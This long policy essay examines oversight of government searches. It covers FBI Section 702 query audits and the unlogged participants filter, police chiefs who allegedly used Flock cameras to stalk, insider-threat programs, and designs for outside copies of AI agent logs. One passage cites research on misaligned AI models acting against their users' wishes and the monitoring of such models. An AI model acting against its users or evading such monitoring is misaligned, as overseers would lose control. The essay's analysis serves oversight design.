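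In the following year the department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 U.S. person queries and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the three-part standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the employee left out a limit on the search, such as restricting it to one type of case, and only 18 because they lacked a sufficient factual basis. Most of the other 59 violations had a proper purpose but no attorney's approval, and many of those dated from the first two months of the new rule.

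The department's lawyers partly credited the approvals for the improvement. Most of the remaining failures happened after an attorney had approved a search, when the employee misspelled a term or forgot a limit. An AI agent's software could prevent these errors by running exactly the search that the attorney approved.

The FBI could do this much checking because the whole bureau ran only 9,089 queries a year, or about 36 each working day. The example agency's investigators, by comparison, give their agents 40,000 tasks a day.

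The audit of "every" query also covers only queries that the employee labeled as being about an American. When the department's lawyers sampled queries labeled as foreign, 66 were about Americans, or 0.6 percent of the sample. One person who relied on outdated guidance had run 37 of them. A wrong label lets a query skip both the attorney and the full audit, so the controls depend on a label entered by the person they are meant to control. An agency could reduce that dependence by having software check the label against phone prefixes, addresses and passport records.

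The national security unit in the FBI's internal audit office had only three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen positions across the office were vacant. The inspectors found the auditors diligent but thought they were largely repeating the Justice Department's work. The inspectors recommended that the department's lawyers keep reading every U.S. person query and that the auditors concentrate on what the lawyers did not cover.

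### What the compliance rates measure

Officials and watchdogs quote several similar rates for the period after the 2024 law, and they measure different things:

| What reviewers checked | Period | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| All labeled U.S. person queries, against every rule | April to November 2024 | 98.5% |
| The same, over a full year | April 2024 to April 2025 | 98.6% |
| The same, against the three-part standard only | April 2024 to April 2025 | 99.3% |
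| Queries labeled as foreign, at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 60 to 90 days at each, April 2024 to January 2025 | 98.6% |

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives the full-year rate as 98.66 percent, but 127 failures among 9,089 queries work out to 98.60.

Comparisons with earlier years are rough because reviewers used to examine only a sample of offices, and one person could distort the result. From December 2023 through May 2024, the error rate in the sampled offices was 5.29 percent. It would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

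The rates also depend on what a reviewer can see. The department's lawyers read the written reason and the approval and could ask the employee for more information. They would more easily notice a reason that failed the standard than a false reason that met it. The inspectors relied on the lawyers' judgments and did not examine individual queries.

### The fall in searches

The number of U.S. person queries fell much faster than the error rate. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives the totals through 2024, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives the one for 2025:

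| Year ending in November | U.S. person queries | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Office of Internal Auditing created |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Users must opt in; attorneys approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Approval for sensitive queries |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties; reason required before the search; attorneys approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and audit of every U.S. person query |
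| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 law |

These totals leave out repeated searches for the same term, which is one reason the lawyers' figure of 9,089 is higher than the totals for 2024 and 2025.

The surveillance court welcomed the decline in searches because it meant fewer intrusions. But several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspectors they were very worried that employees were avoiding searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. They suggested that employees were put off by the paperwork, the repeated questions from auditors, and the fear of punishment for an honest mistake. Employees called losing access "FISA jail". Many queries also return nothing, so an employee might decide that a search was not worth the trouble.

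The evidence for this worry is thin. Nobody has studied the reasons for the decline, and none of the employees who run queries said they had held back themselves, only that they had heard of colleagues who did. Since June 2023, one midsize field office has required a written reason and an attorney's approval for all Section 702 queries, including those about foreigners. Its attorneys said the work was manageable, and its agents liked having "top cover" if someone later questioned a search. But the count fell by 90 percent in the year that universal approval began, and it seems unlikely that nine out of ten earlier searches had been pointless.

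According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the Justice Department had heard that some employees were reading through intercepted messages by hand to avoid running a query. This is slow, may expose more of people's private lives than a narrow search would, and leaves no query for anyone to approve or audit. If an agency makes its AI agents tiresome to use, some investigators will probably go back to searching databases directly.

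### The filter that did not count as a search

Since 2014 the FBI's main system for this data had included a participants filter. An analyst who had searched for a foreign target's email address could open a list of everyone who had exchanged messages with the target, select one person, and read only that person's messages. Selecting an American had the same effect as searching for that American, but the software did not treat it as a query. It did not prompt the analyst for a reason or an approval, and it kept no record for auditors to review.

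The Justice Department's lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024, during a review at a field office. They did not have their own access to the system and normally worked from its logs, which did not record the filter's use. In February 2025 they concluded that each use of the filter was a query, and the FBI turned it off. The FBI turned it back on later that year, after changing the software to record each use and show the usual prompts.

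Critics of the program think this undermines the official figures. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 and the compliance rate are unknown because the official figures leave out an entire category of searches. Many of the filter searches probably broke the rules requiring approval and written reasons, since the software never prompted users for either.

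The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the risk to privacy was probably minimal. The filter almost always showed a subset of the messages that the first search had returned, so the analyst could have found them by scrolling. The Justice Department likewise thought most filter searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the three-part standard if the first search had.

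Both sides are largely right because they are answering different questions. The filter probably gave analysts few messages they couldn't otherwise have read. But the rules on U.S. person queries are meant to control picking one American out of thousands of messages, and nobody can now find out how often analysts did this or why. The 98.6 percent rate therefore covers only the searches the system recorded.

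### Why agents make this gap wider

Most of the rules came after the FBI built the filter, which was not meant to get around them. With AI agents, the rules about queries came first, and agencies are now adding tools that can retrieve the same information in ways the people who wrote those rules didn't have in mind.

Any agent that lets its user ask follow-up questions can work like the filter. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to search for a foreign target, and the agent loads 400 of the target's messages into its working memory. The analyst then asks, "What has the woman in Ohio told him about her divorce?" The agent can answer from the loaded messages without another search. The database's log shows one query about a foreigner, although the analyst has also read about an American's private life.

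Searches by description create a similar problem. The FBI's procedures define a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve information, and a U.S. person query as one whose terms are likely to identify a specific American. A request for "anyone in the Midwest who sounded frightened of him" identifies no specific American, but the answer may name three. An agency can close this gap by applying its rules to the answer as well as the request. Before an agent shows an official information about a person he has not yet justified looking up, the software would ask for a reason and, where the rules require it, an approval. It would log the disclosure even if the agent had sent no new query to the database.

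New features also need testing before staff can use them. A tester could search for the same fictional American through every button, filter and chat window, then check that each attempt produced a prompt and a log entry. The FBI's filter would have failed such a test in minutes. The problem went unnoticed for years because overseers reviewed the logs much more often than they watched anyone use the system.

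Most public proposals for AI in this program would use it to check searches. In 2023 the oversight board recommended that the FBI look into automated review and machine learning to support its manual audits. Congress then ordered a study of software that could monitor compliance almost in real time. The study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to install such software within a year. Witnesses described the main search system as "ancient" and "brittle", and the FBI plans to replace it.

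The Office of Internal Auditing has also developed a training tool called Query Assistant, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why. Its developers have considered using machine learning to help employees write their justifications, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. That could reduce paperwork and honest mistakes, but auditors would learn less from the justifications, as they would if an AI agent wrote them. The tool could instead prompt employees for missing facts and let them write the justifications themselves.

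### The court's objections and the lapse of the law

In a classified opinion in March 2026, the surveillance court reportedly objected that the FBI was using a tool similar to the earlier filter without following the 2024 rules, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. It reportedly also objected that the NSA and the CIA had such tools. If the reports are accurate, the agencies repeated the problem within about a year of fixing it. This account comes from the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times and The Washington Post. The Brennan Center is an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the program. The opinion had still not been published in early December, so outsiders can't judge how closely the newer tools resemble the old filter.

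Critics want Congress to require a warrant or similar court order before the FBI reads Americans' messages. Such a proposal failed in the House by a single vote in 2024. Just Security argues that the fall in queries has made warrants practical, since a few thousand requests would not overwhelm the courts. It also argues that employees would have less reason to avoid proper searches, because the only penalty for a weak application would be a judge's refusal. A judge would be more independent than an FBI attorney. But a warrant rule, like the existing rules, would have missed the participants filter, because employees did not think of using it as a search.

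Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties (ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) covered the final hours). Collection continues because the court approved it in March for another year, which by the Brennan Center's calculation runs until March 17, 2027. The court also approves the FBI's rules for queries, so those presumably still apply. The legal duty to audit every U.S. person query was due to end by April 20, 2026, but the FBI had told the inspector general that it would keep reviewing them all with the Justice Department.

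In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to do so through the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably change the program, took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also wanted to renew the law before then. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

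### Mistakes and personal misuse

Most of the FBI's violations were mistakes or work-related searches that were too broad. The record is therefore much more useful for learning how to get people to follow a complicated rule than for learning how to deter someone who wants to spy on an ex.

The FBI treats personal searches as serious misconduct. Its rules require that an employee who looks up a romantic interest be referred directly to the Inspection Division. But from June 2023 to November 2024, the bureau reported no queries unrelated to its investigations, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The one employee it referred for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct had searched for members of media organizations without the required approval.

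Deterrence may explain part of that clean record, since employees knew that an attorney would read each request and that two auditors would check afterward. There are at least two other explanations. One is that auditors may have missed some personal searches, because a false reason tied to a real case can look like a true one.

The other is that the data is little use to most stalkers. The FBI holds messages from about 3 percent of the program's foreign targets, so a former partner would appear only if she had communicated with one of those targets or one of them had mentioned her. A license-plate reader can show where almost anyone's car was last night. An employee with access to both would have little reason to choose the system with three layers of review, and his agency would learn nothing about his plate searches from that system's clean record.

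## Checking the people who run the controls

A court and Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI review the bureau's searches of intercepted communications, so a senior FBI official who misused the system could not count on hiding it. In many police departments, however, everyone who reviews searches works for the chief. An agency that gives its staff AI agents also needs people to set permissions, approve requests, maintain the logs and investigate complaints, and any of them might want to look up a former partner.

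Suppose the example agency has 40 such people in addition to its 2,000 investigators. If they are as likely as the investigators to misuse the agent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 percent

### Chiefs and investigators among the accused

The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, who allegedly ran about 600 searches on his former girlfriend and her daughter, led the department that should have checked his searches. According to The Washington Post, Flock tells agencies that they can write their own rules for using its cameras, and agency leaders decide who gets a login. Five days before state agents announced the chief's arrest, the town posted a photo of him with the mayor and council, celebrating 20 years of "dedicated service". A chief who is misusing the cameras has a reason not to look closely at anyone's log. The Institute for Justice lists a second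 Braselton officer, whom the department fired over alleged misuse in 2024 and 2025, when the chief was allegedly running his own searches.

The police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, allegedly used Flock cameras to follow his ex-wife while she was seeking an order of protection against him, and told other officers to track her too. His deputy chief allegedly used the cameras to stalk the same woman. Both men resigned in August 2026. *Creve Coeur police in 'state of chaos' as former chief investigated* (Warnecke and Stein, 2026) reports that the village accepted the resignations of the chief and two other officers without explanation, and that the state police confirmed an investigation but gave no details. If the allegations are true, requiring the chief and his deputy to approve each other's searches would not have prevented the misuse. The officers the chief enlisted can at least testify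 about what he told them, but with an AI agent he could have tracked her without involving them.

The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend. KSCPOST's *Integrity Bulletin* (2025), published by the commission that certifies Kansas police, describes an unnamed officer whose case matches his. That officer ran the woman's plate 164 times and the boyfriend's 64 times, and followed the couple in an agency vehicle. He first claimed the searches were legitimate police work, then admitted jealousy was involved. The commission revoked his certification.

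One Illinois officer worked for two departments at once, as an officer in Prairie Grove and as the chief in Holiday Hills. After his arrest for allegedly searching for several former partners, Prairie Grove fired him. Holiday Hills put his employment under review, according to the Institute for Justice.

The Idaho sheriff who looked up his wife's car was elected, so no boss could suspend him. His successor told the Post that the sheriff kept searching several times a day in the weeks after the state attorney general received a complaint about him.

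The detective accused in Milwaukee worked in internal affairs, which investigates other officers. He was one of the main investigators in the case of an officer who had tracked a woman and her former partner, and he spoke to that officer's victims. Jannene (2026), in *Investigator In Flock Stalking Case Now Charged With Felony Misuse of System*, reports that prosecutors accuse the detective of running 20 searches of his own on two people between January 2024 and January 2025. He labeled them "training" or "test". He also allegedly hid a GPS tracker on one victim's car. The officer he investigated has since pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. The detective pleaded not guilty in August 2026, after the department fired him, according to NBC26's *Fired Milwaukee detective pleads not guilty to charges*.

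The detective allegedly made all of his searches before he was assigned to the other officer's case, and the department did not know about either man until victims came forward, according to TMJ4's *Milwaukee police chief defends Flock cameras after 2nd officer charged with misuse*. Flock's co-founder Paige Todd told the station that when misuse happens "it will be found", because the company's system audits everything. In this case the victim went to the police in February 2026, more than a year after the last search. Twenty searches in a year would not stand out in most logs, and an auditor puzzled by the word "test" might well have asked internal affairs about it.

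Milwaukee's police department passed the case to the district attorney because of the detective's role in the earlier investigation. The police chief told TMJ4 that the department could have handled it internally "but we did not choose that route". He made the right choice, but a chief who wanted to protect the detective could have kept the case inside the department.

### Which controls depend on the chain of command

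Most of the controls that could stop an ordinary investigator assume that somebody above him is honest:

| Control | Who often runs it | What a dishonest chief or internal investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | An administrator who works for the chief | Widen his own access |
| A second person's approval | A subordinate or close colleague | Put pressure on the approver |
| Review of emergency claims | A supervisor | Accept his own claim |
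| Automatic alerts and lockouts | An administrator or senior officer | Dismiss the alert and unlock the account |
| Log audits | Internal affairs | Leave his own searches out |
| Discipline | The chief | Close the inquiry or warn the suspect |

Flock's newer safeguards have this weakness. According to the company's announcement, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (Augusta CEO, 2026), the software sends suspicious searches to "system administrators or command staff". WKBW reported that an administrator at the agency also reviews lockouts. Flock could send alerts about a chief to someone outside the department, but Langley, its chief executive, has said he doesn't think it is Flock's job "to police the police". He has a point, since a company that sells to police chiefs is badly placed to discipline them. The alerts would have to go to someone outside both the department and Flock.

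A few controls work the same way for everyone. A model trained to refuse stalking requests will refuse a chief as readily as a clerk, unless the agency instructs it to treat leaders differently. A log is also safer from a chief if someone he does not control has a copy. The Braselton chief's searches included cameras in Capitola, California, and activists there found the searches through public-records requests, according to the campaign site Ban the Cams' *Georgia police chief, arrested for using Flock cameras for stalking and harassment* (2025). Capitola had a copy of the records, over which he had no authority, because of how Flock's network happened to work. The company has since removed plates and officers' names from the logs it shares between agencies.

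### Insider-threat programs

US agencies that handle classified information already have offices that watch agency staff. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to the website WikiLeaks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats. The order also created a task force to help agencies do so.

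*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the task force's 2012 definition of an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorized access will use it to harm US security, whether or not they mean to. The definition lists espionage, terrorism, leaks of national security information, and loss of or damage to an agency's resources.

Minimum standards followed in November 2012. Each agency has to put a senior official in charge, train its cleared staff to recognize and report warning signs, and monitor what users do on classified networks. It also needs a central team that can combine security files, personnel records and computer logs. The monitoring software can record keystrokes and capture images of a user's screen.

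The government has since added continuous vetting. It used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, so an arrest could go unnoticed for years if the employee did not report it. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now alert the agency much sooner.

A similar check could help prevent stalking. According to the Institute for Justice, the Shively, Kentucky, officer allegedly searched thousands of times for his child's mother even though she had an order of protection against him. A police department that automatically checked its staff against new protection orders could have blocked his searches for her plate or suspended his access when a judge issued the order.

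### What inspectors found

Agencies were slow to put the standards into practice. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed six parts of the Defense Department. All six had begun insider-threat programs, but only three had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like, which anomaly detection depends on. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general found that parts of the department did not consistently report insider incidents to the central office responsible for analyzing them. Someone who caused trouble in one part of the military could therefore move to another without the new unit knowing about it.

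The best-known failure involved Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, who shared classified documents with an online chat group before his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general published a report on his unit that December. Colleagues had seen him reading intelligence he did not need for his job, and once saw him taking notes from it. Supervisors told him to stop, but he continued.

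The main failure was in reporting. According to the inspector general, a few people in the unit had a fairly complete picture of what Teixeira was doing and deliberately withheld some of it from security officials, some because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. The investigation found no evidence that supervisors had known about the leaks themselves. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge later sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

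The unit had a program, trained staff and clear warning signs, but the people who knew about the problem preferred to deal with it themselves and did not report it. A supervisor who receives an alert about an investigator's AI agent could do the same, out of friendship or to avoid ruining a career over what looks like a small lapse. An agency can make this harder by sending each alert to the supervisor and an outside reviewer at the same time. It can also start with a mild response, such as a question about the search, so that colleagues have less reason to fear an overreaction.

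Nobody can say with much confidence how many insiders these programs stop. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an immature discipline compared with cybersecurity and note that many of its practices rest on limited evidence. Inspectors have mostly checked whether an agency has set up the required parts of a program, which is much easier than measuring whether those parts work.

### How well these programs fit personal misuse

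The government built these programs to stop leaks and spying, so they look for signs such as large downloads, unexplained wealth and unreported foreign contacts. An investigator who looks up his ex-wife's new address may show none of these signs. Even an analyst who noticed the search might decide it was outside the program's scope, since it does no obvious harm to the security of the United States.

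The programs also cover only a small part of the government's records about people. The executive order applies to agencies with access to classified networks, and the required monitoring covers those networks. Most tax, benefits and police records are not classified. State and local police do not have to run such programs for their own databases.

The central team is the part most worth copying. A divorce, a complaint from a former partner and a series of late-night searches may each look unremarkable to the office that knows about it, but together they are a strong warning. A police department would need to set careful limits on such a team, because it would know a lot about the private lives of honest staff.

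AI agents create a further gap. Pistillo and colleagues note that most rules on insider threats refer to people, so an AI model with access to classified systems may fall outside them. They worry about models that act against their users' wishes and recommend monitoring the models continuously. The same monitoring would also help when the user is at fault. Software that records an official's screen can capture his instruction and the agent's answer, but it misses the searches in between, which take place on other computers.

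Insider-threat programs also have the same weakness as other internal controls. The senior official in charge works for the head of the agency, whom the program may need to investigate.

### The danger to whistleblowers

Monitoring designed to catch misuse can also expose people who report it. Under Executive Order 13587, the insider threat programs it requires must not seek to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But managers who read an employee's messages may find out about a complaint even if they aren't looking for one.

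Monitoring can give an agency access to whistleblowers' complaints about it, as happened at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Beginning in 2010, the FDA put monitoring software on the computers of several scientists who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. Officials said they were trying to find out who had leaked companies' confidential information. The software also captured the scientists' messages to congressional staff and drafts of complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. The FDA used the same kind of software as insider-threat programs, though it was not running one under the later executive order.

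An AI agent's log could be even more revealing. If an employee asked the agent to help draft a complaint about the director, the log would store the draft, the time and the employee's name. Gathering evidence can also look like misuse. If a deputy suspects that a sheriff is stalking his own wife, the deputy may need to look up her plate in the audit log, and the sheriff could accuse him of prying into a colleague's family.

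People outside the agency face a similar risk. The victim in the Milwaukee detective's case tried to report him anonymously, but investigators identified the victim. According to the criminal complaint, this upset the victim.

An agency can reduce the danger by giving staff a way to contact the inspector general that managers cannot monitor, and by keeping complaints out of the agent. Somebody outside the agency should also have to approve any misuse inquiry that managers want to open into an employee who recently reported one of them. An employee who did misuse the agent could occasionally file a complaint to delay his own case, so the outsider would need to decide within days.

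### What outside watchdogs can see and do

An outside check needs to see the misuse, have some power to act on it, and survive the anger of the people it investigates. Existing bodies differ in all of these respects:

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | Who can dismiss its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Cooperation from agency staff and documents from outsiders, but not changes in policy or discipline | The president or, at some smaller agencies, the agency's leadership |
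| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programs, including classified records | Access to agency records, but not changes | In practice, the president |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government submits, including its reports of violations | Changes to a program, by refusing to approve it | Congress, through impeachment |
| Ordinary federal courts | Evidence in cases that somebody brings | Testimony, damages and punishment | Congress, through impeachment |
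| Congress | Whatever it asks for and can obtain | Testimony and documents, and changes through laws and budgets | Voters, or two-thirds of a member's own chamber |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Interception, communications data and other covert powers | Documents, access to systems and, for many powers, a halt to the surveillance | The prime minister, normally only if both houses of Parliament agree |

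Inspectors general are the most useful US bodies for checking personal misuse, because they investigate individuals and can read an agency's logs without waiting for a lawsuit. However, they have to persuade someone else to act on what they find. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Justice, can also block some investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must be notified.

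The other national bodies mainly examine programs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board produced detailed figures on categories of FBI searches, but it does not investigate an analyst who has looked up a girlfriend. The surveillance court depends heavily on the government to report its own violations. Congress can demand almost anything, but its members and their small staffs have little time to read logs.

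The UK's commissioner has a stronger position. The commissioner must be a current or former senior judge and serves a three-year term. The commissioner's inspectors can access an agency's systems directly. In most non-urgent cases, police who want to know whom someone has phoned must first get approval from officials acting for the commissioner, so a chief constable cannot approve the request himself. The commissioner must also tell people about serious errors that harmed them if doing so is in the public interest. But the office does not supervise routine searches of ordinary police databases, which is where an officer would look for an ex's address.

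Local police departments often have no dedicated watchdog with access to their logs. In the cases of the chiefs and the sheriff, outside scrutiny came from state bodies: investigators in Georgia and Illinois, the attorney general in Idaho, and the certification commission in Kansas. In Georgia, the state acted after the victim complained to a court and a sheriff's office. A state body that received the logs automatically could have found the evidence without her.

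### The removals of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the one at the Defense Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

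Days after dismissing the inspectors general, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Two of them sued and won in a trial court in May 2025, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It listed only one member, Beth Williams, when its staff published their report on Section 702 in April 2026. A full board had approved the project in December 2024, the month before the removals.

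Some oversight continued after the removals. The board's staff finished their report, and in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general published a detailed, critical review of the FBI's searches. Supporters of the president's power to dismiss officials make a serious argument that those who wield executive power should answer to someone voters can remove. That argument is weaker for a watchdog that can only read records and publish what it finds, because it has little power to abuse.

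A president is unlikely to dismiss an inspector general to protect an ordinary investigator who looks up an ex. The danger is greater when the suspect is an agency head or a political ally. An inspector general who expects to be fired for investigating such a person may decide not to open the case, and nobody could count the cases avoided this way.

Officials can also weaken a watchdog by withholding its funding. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, and several of their websites went offline for a time, including some that employees and the public used to report misconduct.

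### Giving an outside body a copy of the logs

An outsider who holds recent hashes of a log can show that a chief has altered an entry, but can't restore the original text. If an outside body holds a complete copy of the log, the chief gains nothing by deleting his own.

The agent's software would send each log entry to the outside body immediately, bypassing the agency's log administrators. Storing the entries would cost very little. During an outage, the software could hold new entries for an hour and then block all non-emergency searches about people. Without that rule, a leader could hide searches by cutting the connection.

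The rules would also have to prevent leaders from exempting themselves. The director's account would produce the same log entries as everyone else's, and nobody at the agency could create an unlogged account. Each night, the outside body would compare its copy of the log with the databases' own records to look for searches that had bypassed the agent. Every alert would go to at least one person who was neither its subject nor someone who reported to the subject. Everyone else at the agency reports to the director, so alerts about the director would go to the outside body.

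The outside body could read every task the agency's leaders and internal investigators give to agents without much work. If each of the 40 people who run the example agency's controls gave an agent five tasks a day, reading all 200 at three minutes each would take ten hours a day, a little more than one full-time job. The outside body could then leave most of the investigators' 40,000 daily tasks to the agency's own auditors and check a sample of the auditors' decisions.

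Besides read access, the outside body would need at least the power to suspend an account briefly during an investigation. In Idaho, the sheriff's chief deputy could report his boss but apparently had no way to cut off his access, and the sheriff still had an account months later. Limiting suspensions to two weeks, renewable only by a judge, would reduce the damage if the outside body made a mistake.

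The harder question is where to put such a body. In the United States, the events of 2025 suggest that a president could dismiss its leaders if it were inside the executive branch. GAO could house it, because GAO works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. However, presidents of both parties would probably resist sending the legislature live records of criminal and intelligence investigations, and the courts would be unlikely to let an arm of Congress suspend an executive official's account. GAO might hold the copy and report what it found, while a judge ordered any suspension. For local police, a state could give the job to an office with several members serving staggered terms, some chosen by the legislature and some by the courts.

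### The cost to secrecy

If logs can expose informants, keeping a second copy gives spies and criminals another place to steal the logs from. Foreign partners also share material with intelligence agencies on condition that the agencies do not pass it on, and a partner that distrusted the outside body could share less.

The outside body can check for misuse without reading most of the records it holds. The agent's software could encrypt the names, instructions and results with a key that only a court holds, and leave the official's identity, the time, the case number and the type of record readable. It would show a code in place of each searched person's name or license plate, and the code would stay the same across searches. The outside body could then see that a chief had searched for the same unknown person 300 times without a linked case, and ask a judge to unlock those entries.

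An ordinary hash would not be safe enough for the codes, because a modern computer can quickly hash every possible plate and match each code to its plate. Seven letters and digits allow at most 36⁷, or about 78 billion, combinations. The software should therefore mix in a secret key that the outside body does not have. A dishonest administrator could change the key every day to hide repeated searches, but every official's repeat count would then fall sharply at the same time, which the outside body would notice.

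When the contents are sealed, nobody can see the name or the instruction, so a single improper search looks much like a proper one. For the 40 people who run the controls, the outside body would therefore need to read the entries in full, under tighter security and with fewer readers. It could exclude a small set of exceptionally sensitive cases if a judge agreed to each exclusion in advance. The agency's director should not be able to request an exclusion alone, since an investigation that nobody outside can see would be an easy place to hide a personal search.

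The outside body's staff could also misuse the logs. Whenever a staff member opened an entry, the software could send a record of the access to the agency's inspector general, who would know which cases that person had been assigned.
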